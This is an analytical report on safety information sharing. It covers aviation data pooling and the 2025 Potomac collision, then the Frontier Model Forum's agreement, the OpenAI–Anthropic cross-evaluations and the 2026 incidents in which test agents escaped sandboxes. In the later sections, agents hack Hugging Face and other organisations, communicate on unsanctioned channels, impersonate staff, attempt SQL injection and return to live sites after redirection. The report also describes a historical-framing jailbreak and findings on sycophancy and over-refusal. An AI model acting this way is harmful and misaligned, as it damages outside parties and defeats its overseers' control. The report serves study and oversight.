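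A project in the Asia Pacific region combined the two approaches. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* describes a three-year trial, begun in 2017, that Singapore, the Philippines, Indonesia and Japan agreed to finance. The region has no single regulator like the FAA. MITRE, again the neutral third party, combined the governments' reports with data that airlines had already given to IATA and with aircraft position signals bought from commercial suppliers. In its early work on collision risk, MITRE found that near misses were more common at the borders between countries, where no one government would have had all the data.

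Europe's counterpart to ASIAS is Data4Safety, a voluntary partnership led by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The regulator therefore has a more direct role than in the United States, where MITRE acts as an intermediary between the FAA and the airlines' records. The two programmes cooperate, and in 2020 the FAA named Data4Safety among the efforts it was building on to speed up its own work.

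## What pooled data missed before the January 2025 collision over Washington

At 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, the most in any US air accident since 2001. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS, whose analysts could already search radar records of thousands of close approaches between airliners and helicopters near the airport.

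The jet was landing on runway 33, and its path crossed Route 4, a published helicopter route along the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent, and closer if it flew further out over the water. The helicopter's altimeters also probably read about 100 feet too low, because several small errors, each within permitted limits, had added up. A crew that saw 200 feet on the altimeter could therefore have been at 300 feet, above the airliner's path at the bank. The controller relied on the helicopter crew to see and avoid the jet, but the instructor pilot had probably picked out the wrong aircraft in the dark.

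### How close the aircraft came

After the collision, ASIAS analysts used radar data to count close approaches between commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The count covered October 2021 to December 2024, when the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 nautical mile | under 400 feet | 15,214 | 13 a day |
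| under 600 feet | under 400 feet | 210 | 5 a month |
| under 1,500 feet | under 200 feet | 85 | 2 a month |

The two smaller groups are part of the 15,214 and may overlap. The NTSB first announced the totals of 15,214 and 85 in March 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025), and the final report confirms both. The report lists the 85 most serious events as 0.004% of operations, but its own counts work out to 0.009%.

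Many of the 15,214 events may have been routine. A controller can let a helicopter pass near an airliner once the helicopter's pilot reports seeing it, and radar does not record whether that happened. Members of Congress overstated the danger in a *Congressional Response Letter to NTSB Preliminary Report*, published by Rep. Beyer's office. They wrote that in all 15,214 events the airliner's collision-avoidance system had issued a "resolution advisory", a command to climb or descend. Airlines' recorder data show only 78 such commands caused by helicopters near the airport from 2021 to 2024. But that count understates the danger, because the system gives no commands to an airliner descending below 900 feet.

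Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the Board that the first estimates of close approaches conflicted with later ones. Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was no standard definition of a close approach. The FAA therefore had no consistent way to tell whether 15,214 close approaches was a high number for a busy airport with many helicopters.

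### Who held the records

Several separate systems contained signs of the danger. The figures below come from the NTSB, cover different periods and may count the same event more than once.

| Records | Who could search them | Airliner and helicopter encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | the pilot's airline, ASIAS | 85 reports, 2020–2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | 26 reports, 2011–2023 |
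| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | 90 reports, 2013–2024 |
| NASA's reporting system | anyone | 33 reports, 1988–2024 |
| Airlines' flight recorders | the airline, ASIAS | 78 commands and 5,328 milder alerts, 2021–2024 |
| ARIA, FAA software that scores encounters on radar by risk | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | 15,214 events, 2021–2024 |
| PDARS, an FAA archive of flight paths | FAA air traffic staff | 348 within 500 feet, 2018–2025 |
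| Army near-miss reports | the Army | none |

The 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 about the airport, or about one in 190. The radar systems were better suited to finding a pattern, but nobody routinely counted the encounters in either. FAA staff used PDARS mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. ASIAS had access to ARIA's data but did not monitor them for close approaches.

### What the Army did not collect

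The Army did not take part in ASIAS or analyse flight data from its helicopters to find hazards. Defense Department policy required it to do so, but an Army safety official testified that the department had declined to pay for the programme. Army pilots could file near-miss reports, but none had filed one about the Washington area.

Individual pilots had little reason to suspect a problem. When aircraft were landing towards the north, controllers sent only about 7% of them to runway 33. One Army pilot estimated that he had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times. Each time, the tower had told him to wait, and the possibility of a conflict had "never even crossed his mind".

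Helicopters flying too high would have been an easier problem to find. After the collision, the FAA analysed 13 months of radar data for the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft met. Of 523 helicopter flights, 260 (49%) had exceeded the route's altitude ceiling at least once. The NTSB concluded that the Army would probably have discovered this if it had been analysing its own flights.

Better airline records would probably have done little to expose the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing held the missing information. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so airlines did not know to look for its effects. Their flight recorders would also have captured few examples,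 because MCAS became dangerous only when the sensor failed. Boeing knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, but ASIAS pools flight records, not manufacturers' design analyses.

### What the FAA did not share

PSA sent its data to ASIAS and checked the programme's figures every month, although they were three to six months old. PSA could not see the close approaches recorded in ARIA or PDARS, and it identified no heightened risk of collision with helicopters. Those radar records belonged to the government, so confidentiality between airlines doesn't explain why PSA couldn't see them.

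If a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an avoidance command in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot may never find out, and the FAA had no established process for telling the operator. One operator changed its procedures after learning that it had been involved in such events, and an Army representative testified that the information would have been valuable. The FAA also ran a programme that matched pilots' reports with controllers' reports of the same event, but neither the Army nor the area's civilian helicopter operators took part.

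The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had pointed out a similar gap in a 2021 study of helicopter noise in Washington. It recommended that the FAA set up a way to exchange noise data with operators, and the Department of Transportation agreed. When the aircraft collided, there was still no formal process at the airport for exchanging information about helicopter traffic or close calls.

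### Why routine monitoring found nothing unusual

Before the accident, the FAA and ASIAS monitored collision risk nationwide, and their analyses did not identify the airport as an outlier. Airliners there received 13.9 climb-or-descend commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked.

These figures were reassuring partly because they left out the last 900 feet of the descent, where an airliner bound for runway 33 crossed Route 4. The collision-avoidance system issues a milder alert at lower heights, which warns of nearby traffic without telling the crew what to do. But about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those alerts for analysis. ASIAS data showed some risk near two bridges further from the airport, where airliners were high enough for the system to issue commands.

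An airport-wide average can also hide a danger on one runway. If 7% of landings used a runway that was five times as risky as the others, the average risk would be 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 5 = 1.28 times the risk on the other runways. Analysts could easily mistake that for an ordinary difference between airports. The earlier comparison of an airline with the industry average at one airport has the same weakness, because it works only if the average covers the right group of flights.

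FAA staff reviewed 874 encounters near the airport that ARIA flagged as risky between June 2022 and May 2025. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during those years. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding patterns across many encounters, but withdrew it after three months to revise it. When the NTSB finished its report, the FAA had no date for introducing the process nationally.

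### What controllers had already proposed

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 collision. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or replies.

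In 2022 the group tried a smaller change, using ARIA's output to choose three "hotspots" to mark on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. Investigators later criticised the FAA for not doing this kind of analysis, which the group had already done for one airport. The FAA adopted the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which were meant to reduce noise, but rejected the hotspots. The manager of its charting office testified that the term "hotspot" applied to movement on the ground and that the chart's specification did not include such markings.

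FAA rules called for an annual review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce evidence of any such review for Washington. A reviewer could have calculated the 75-foot gap between helicopters and landing planes from the published route and the runway's normal descent angle, without any pooled data. I think the failure to act on the warnings therefore mattered more than the failure to count the encounters.

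There were reasons not to act, however. Police, medical and military helicopters used the route, and the NTSB called it critical that public safety helicopters have an alternative. No one knows what evidence the controllers presented in 2013, but a count like the one ASIAS produced after the crash might have made their proposal harder to refuse.

### The Board's findings and the government's response

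The NTSB's list of causes began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review routes and data regularly or act on recommendations. The board also blamed overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

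The government largely accepted the criticism of its analysis. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, said in March 2025, "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed to see we had this risk" (quoted in WTOP, *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac*, 2025). FAA officials later conceded at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. Duffy's explanation is incomplete because the tower's controllers had analysed some of the data and the FAA had turned down their proposal.

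The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations, it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. By January 2026 it had removed all of Routes 4 and 6, created a replacement path with a defined width, and redrawn several helicopter zones. It also searched for conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, using PDARS, collision-avoidance records and near-collision reports. The FAA told the NTSB that it had analysed Washington separately, but it had not handed over that analysis by the time the Board finished its report.

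The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026, with 33 of the recommendations addressed to the FAA. In one, the Board asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations. The database would give airlines, helicopter operators and the public information that previously only FAA staff and ASIAS analysts could readily search. It could rely on government radar, so it would not need to expose the pilot reports and recorder data that airlines volunteer.

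The Board also recommended that the FAA promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in a close call, and that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data. It asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic facilities share data with outsiders. Separately, the FAA announced in December 2025 that it would replace its divisions' safety management systems with a single one.

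The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, noted that the Board had issued 40 after two airline crashes, in 2001 and 2009, and that the FAA had taken no action on 13 of them.

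## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share certain safety information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as a non-profit industry body. Amazon and Meta joined later, and those six companies were still the only members in June 2026.

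According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the staff spent about a year with members' technical experts and lawyers, working out what the firms could share and what legal protection they would need. Meanwhile, the staff tried the simpler step of alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) or OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The agreement goes further by covering information that a firm has not published.

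The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share, so signing it does not seem to oblige a firm to share anything. The Forum has not said whether a member must share information to receive it. If there is no such rule, a member could read its rivals' warnings and withhold its own, as in the two-firm example with an open pool, though in a group of six the others might soon notice.

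### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information.

*Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. OpenAI (2025) describes a jailbreak that worked on rival firms' models. The user rewrites a harmful request as a question about how people did the same thing in the past. This often worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and, less consistently, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better. A firm that discovers such a method can warn rivals whose models probably have the same flaw, and a firm whose model resists it may be able to explain why.

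*Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. For example, a developer might find that an intruder used stolen staff passwords to search for the files that store a model. It could send the intruder's internet addresses to the other members, who could look for them in their own logs. The definition concerns attacks on models, so it may not cover a criminal who signs up as an ordinary customer and uses a model to write ransomware.

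*Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking skill. A developer that saw such a result before release could warn the others that their own next models might soon do the same. Firms probably find this kind of information the hardest to share, because rivals would also learn how good an unreleased product is.

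The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope lets the teams that build defences against a particular risk exchange what they need, and that a vague mandate would overwhelm them with low-value material. However, the narrow scope leaves members with no agreed channel for safety problems outside these categories.

### What members may do with it

In its May 2026 brief the Forum published nine purposes for which a member may use what it receives:

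| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust its training methods for safety, for example by generating artificial examples that close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including simulated attacks |
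| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that notice odd behaviour, break-ins or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

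A firm that receives a jailbreak from a rival may therefore try it on its own models, train them to resist it and add a filter that blocks it. None of the nine uses would let the firm tell customers that the rival's model is unsafe.

Safety and commercial uses are harder to separate in training. A firm might use a rival's collection of borderline biology questions to teach its model which ones to refuse, but the model may also become better at answering the harmless ones, which customers would value. The Forum has not described any audit of how members use the information, or any penalty for misusing it.

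The Forum's account of the other safeguards is just as general. It says that it built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how they work. Outsiders do not know whether the Forum holds the shared material itself or firms send it directly to one another, or whether a recipient learns which rival a warning came from. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal paper that favours more cooperation, also notes that very few details of the mechanism were public.

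The legal protections evidently leave some doubt. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what security information firms may exchange under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that firms volunteer to government agencies. US airlines largely avoid this risk of public disclosure by keeping their records with MITRE.

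### What the Forum reports from the first year

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in February 2026. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask. Three months later, the Forum's brief added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

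These claims come from the Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange and is supported by its members. It has not described any flaw that one member fixed because another reported it. On 29 June 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three publications about the agreement: the original announcement, the February update and the May brief. None contains the text of the agreement, a count of exchanges or an outside evaluation, and the Forum does not appear to have released any of these since.

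All six AI developers have signed the agreement, but nobody outside knows how many contribute regularly. The number of signatories means little without a count of what they share. In 2013, only just over half of ASIAS's member airlines were sending flight-recorder data. A count broken down by category would show whether members exchange the more sensitive information about capabilities or mainly jailbreaks, even if it named no firms. It would not show the most important result, which is how often a warning led another firm to find and repair the same fault.

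### A common scale for jailbreaks

Firms that exchange many jailbreaks need to agree on which ones are urgent. Each company may have its own rating system, much as laboratories had their own grades for damaged tissue. The Forum has drafted a shared system, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares to the standard scores security teams give software flaws.

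The draft concerns jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each one from 0 to 3 on four questions. Two measure severity by asking how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure likelihood by asking how easily someone could discover the jailbreak and how easily they could use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

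The Forum uses the score for added capability as both a floor and a ceiling for the others, because simply adding the scores would give misleading results. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0 for added capability and 3 on each of the other questions, a total of 9. Another scores 3 for added capability and 1 on each of the rest, a total of 6. The first would rank higher because it is easy to find and use, even though it gives an attacker nothing new.

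That score depends on the tools attackers already have, so a jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 if a freely available model can do the same thing by then. The scale can help engineers decide what to fix first, but a fall in average scores over several years would not show that safeguards had improved. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime.

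### Developers outside the agreement

In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on the expansion, and it does not appear to have named a participant since.

Many developers could qualify for membership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies that had published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The Forum has only six members, so at least half of those companies, including Cohere and G42, were outside it. A jailbreak that works on several members' models may well work on the outside companies' models too.

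But a jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 20% with eleven. The Forum could reduce the risk by sending outsiders only a description of the flaw or a test for it, or by waiting until members had repaired their own models, though waiting would leave the outsiders' users exposed for longer.

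The Forum also wants to share some material with governments and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating new ones. He had an obvious interest in that advice, but he also argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster.

### Sharing information about copied models

The Forum exchange outsiders know most about has the strongest commercial motive. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about rivals, especially in China, that used their models' outputs to copy the models. OpenAI confirmed its participation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* in the Hindustan Times, which carried the report.

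The technique is called *distillation*. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, records the answers and trains a cheaper "student" model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models. The dispute is over "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider distills a model in breach of the owner's terms of service.

Pooling information could reveal copying that one company would miss. Suppose a copier wants three million answers and divides the work equally among three developers, using 1,000 accounts at each. Every account requests 1,000 answers, so each might look like a busy customer. If the developers compared notes and found the same 1,000 customers asking all three similar questions, they would have much stronger evidence. Neither the companies nor Bloomberg's sources have said what details the companies exchange. Sharing customer records would raise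 privacy questions that sharing a list of jailbreaks does not.

The companies argue that copying is a safety problem. Meserole said that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a copy may help with an attack that the original would refuse. If the copier then publishes its model for anyone to download, the original developer can't withdraw access. He added that foreign rivals could use copied models to speed up their own development, and that state hackers might then use the results against the United States.

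Bloomberg's source said US officials estimate that copying also costs the companies billions of dollars in annual profit. Chinese developers often release models that anyone can download and run, and these compete with the US firms' products. Hindustan Times notes that the three companies had not provided evidence of how much Chinese progress relies on copying.

The kidney-marker project and ASIAS pooled evidence about dangers in their members' own products or operations, but here the companies are also defending their sales against competitors outside the group. Cooperation against shared competitors might make people safer, but it is a poor test of whether rivals will volunteer evidence that reflects badly on themselves.

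The Forum has not said which category covers copying. It might count as a threat if breaking the terms of service makes access to a model "unauthorised". Although each firm stands to gain from sharing information about copying, the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Meserole testified that more guidance would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation.

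### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Felstead argues that two developers who work together directly can go deeper than a body like the Forum allows and can make binding commitments to each other. The clearest example so far came in the early summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. They published separate reports on 27 August.

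Neither company needed much special access. Each tested models the other already sold, through the public interface that software developers pay to use, and each relaxed some external filters on its own models that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models rather than products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and filters.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
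|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour examined | flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, ability to evade oversight | obeying instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |

The two companies did not have quite equal access. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the private reasoning some models write out before they answer, while OpenAI quoted Claude's reasoning at length in its report.

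For most of its work, Anthropic used an AI "auditor", a version of Claude that invented scenarios and played the user. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations, nearly always without being told which model it was grading. The scores for helping with misuse were averages over about 1,250 long conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, usually when simply asked directly. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but needed more persuasion.

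OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, although it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Models from both companies sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to be delusional. The report's summary ranks o4-mini, like o3, as at least as well behaved as Claude, but the detailed findings place o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures.

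OpenAI found that Claude was very good at protecting secrets in its instructions, and both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of whether models could be tricked into revealing a password. On questions designed to make models invent facts, however, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. OpenAI stressed that frequent refusals make a model less useful, though a user who mostly fears being misled might prefer them.

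The exercise also exposed faults in the software OpenAI used to grade whether a model had resisted a jailbreak. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away tenants because of their age or disability. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the software counted this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, such as credit history, and the software counted this as a failure. Such errors were more common for the two Claude models. After checking many by hand, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage to o3 and o4-mini.

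Anthropic's tests had the opposite bias, because it had built its testing software for Claude and did not use OpenAI's own tool-use system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations, which Anthropic attributed almost entirely to its set-up. It also found that Claude models were much better at hidden sabotage in simulations, but attributed most of the difference to the same kind of mismatch.

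Both companies therefore warned against exact comparisons. Caution also made commercial sense, since neither would welcome being ranked by a competitor. As a result, the reports are more reliable as evidence that a behaviour can occur than as measurements of which firm's models are safer.

The two companies drew different conclusions about repeating the tests. OpenAI found them straightforward to run and thought common software and standards would make future rounds easier. It suggested that independent evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute could help. Anthropic thought close coordination could reveal blind spots but took a lot of organising and sometimes required expertise in unfamiliar models. It expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing, and argued that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

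The public could read the results, including the unflattering ones, whereas it knows almost nothing about what companies share through the Forum. Yet the information was less sensitive, because paying customers could already run many similar tests. It was also becoming outdated, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out and said the new model was substantially better on sycophancy and misuse. Some of the findings, such as those on sycophancy, do not obviously belong in any of the Forum's three categories, so the companies might not have exchanged them under the agreement.

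### What developers promise in their own policies

Developers could make sharing more dependable by committing to it in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how a company will identify dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company used such phrases in a promise to warn other developers, it could still decide each time whether to do so.

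Several of the policies also measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Sharing information could either strengthen or weaken safeguards. A company that learns a rival has stronger safeguards may feel pressure to match them, but one that learns its rivals have weaker safeguards may decide it can relax its own.

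Cooperation has recently grown closer. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three firms planned their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

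*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modelling the authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, a power the Forum has never claimed, but it also answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

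## Sharing AI incidents between developers after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. By then, an agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members had allowed them to warn one another privately for 15 months, but Hugging Face was not part of it. The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

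### How the news came out

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of the July announcements. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the dates of the attack and when OpenAI discovered it. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic tests that went wrong |
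| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, not knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three organisations during tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

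The 16 July notice could alert other platforms to an intruder, but AI developers had little reason to examine their own tests until 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

The more detailed lessons took six weeks to emerge. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The finding could help any developer that runs many agents at once, because it shows that agents meant to be isolated may still communicate.

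### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic had different causes. OpenAI's agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, during a test for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. Anthropic's models had no barrier to break through because a "misunderstanding" with one of its testing partners had left the test environment connected to the internet. Lau and colleagues mention an outside partner only in Anthropic's case and do not name it, so their account does not support blaming one contractor for both failures.

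Anthropic's earliest faulty test took place about three months before the Hugging Face attack. Even if Anthropic had immediately warned other developers to check that their test machines were offline, that would not have stopped an agent that could get out of a closed environment. But if OpenAI had known that Anthropic's models attacked real organisations whenever they could reach them, it might have kept its safeguards on or watched its agents more closely.

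That assumes Anthropic knew in April. It disclosed nine days after OpenAI did, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. If so, Anthropic had nothing to share in the spring, and slow detection did more harm than slow sharing. The United crew that misread the approach to Dulles before TWA Flight 514 knew about their mistake and reported it, but a developer learns that an agent has strayed only if somebody reads the logs or a victim complains.

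The Forum's agreement would have covered part of such a warning. Its "capabilities of concern" include operating autonomously, so Anthropic could have told the other members that its models had broken into real systems. A wrongly connected test environment fits the agreement less clearly, since it is neither a flaw in the model nor an attack on it. Hugging Face, which had the most to gain from a warning in July, could not have received one through the Forum.

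### Disclosures in the autumn

OpenAI responded in September with a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, and published six reports of such cases alongside it. It set itself a deadline of six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). Such a deadline helps only once the company has noticed a problem. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter critical of the big developers, describes OpenAI agents that probed government databases for months, and others that posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge.

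Anthropic's next disclosure, in October, also concerned events from months before. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

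The same month, agents strayed from another test, run by the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They impersonated Epoch staff and attempted an SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website to try to make it run them. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

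Anthropic had announced more than two months earlier that its own tests had reached real organisations, so the general warning was public before Trajectory's agents repeated the problem. However, keeping test agents off the live internet is harder than it sounds, especially as these agents undid the correction. Trajectory's staff also missed some of what happened because a manager had gone on medical leave.

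Trajectory and Epoch published reports on the same day in November, although no regulator had asked for them. Trajectory described its own failures in detail. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards. Neely argues that each organisation was frank because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, and Hugging Face put OpenAI under similar pressure, but such pressure depends on an outside victim noticing, and when an agent tries and fails to leave its test environment, nobody outside the developer finds out.

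### SAFE, a confidential exchange open to the whole industry

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect these failed attempts along with actual breaches. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of over 120 organisations, published the draft on 4 August and invited comments. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the German article *SAFE Working Group*. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft as the start of an open discussion, and the foundation cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example.

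Nvidia and its partners launched the alliance a week earlier to promote open AI tools, noting that defenders had contained the Hugging Face breach with an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia sells the chips that such models need, and a list of failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, would help that campaign. The draft proposes independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, and the same procedures for open and closed systems, apparently to address suspicion of bias.

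Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists the draft's other principles. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Analysts would review the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and the people running it, to find lessons rather than assign blame. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use.

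Organisations affected by an incident would receive "timely notification", but the listed principles set no deadline. Hugging Face would have wanted to know on 20 July whose agents had attacked it, and "timely" could mean that day or the following month. The principles also do not specify who would hold the confidential reports. The European drug companies and the US airlines each chose a custodian before handing anything over.

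Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that existing ways of reporting software flaws do not suit agents. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they give it an identifying number and the maker issues a patch. An agent that uses access it should not have may do so in one run and not in the next, so there may be nothing to number or patch. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable.

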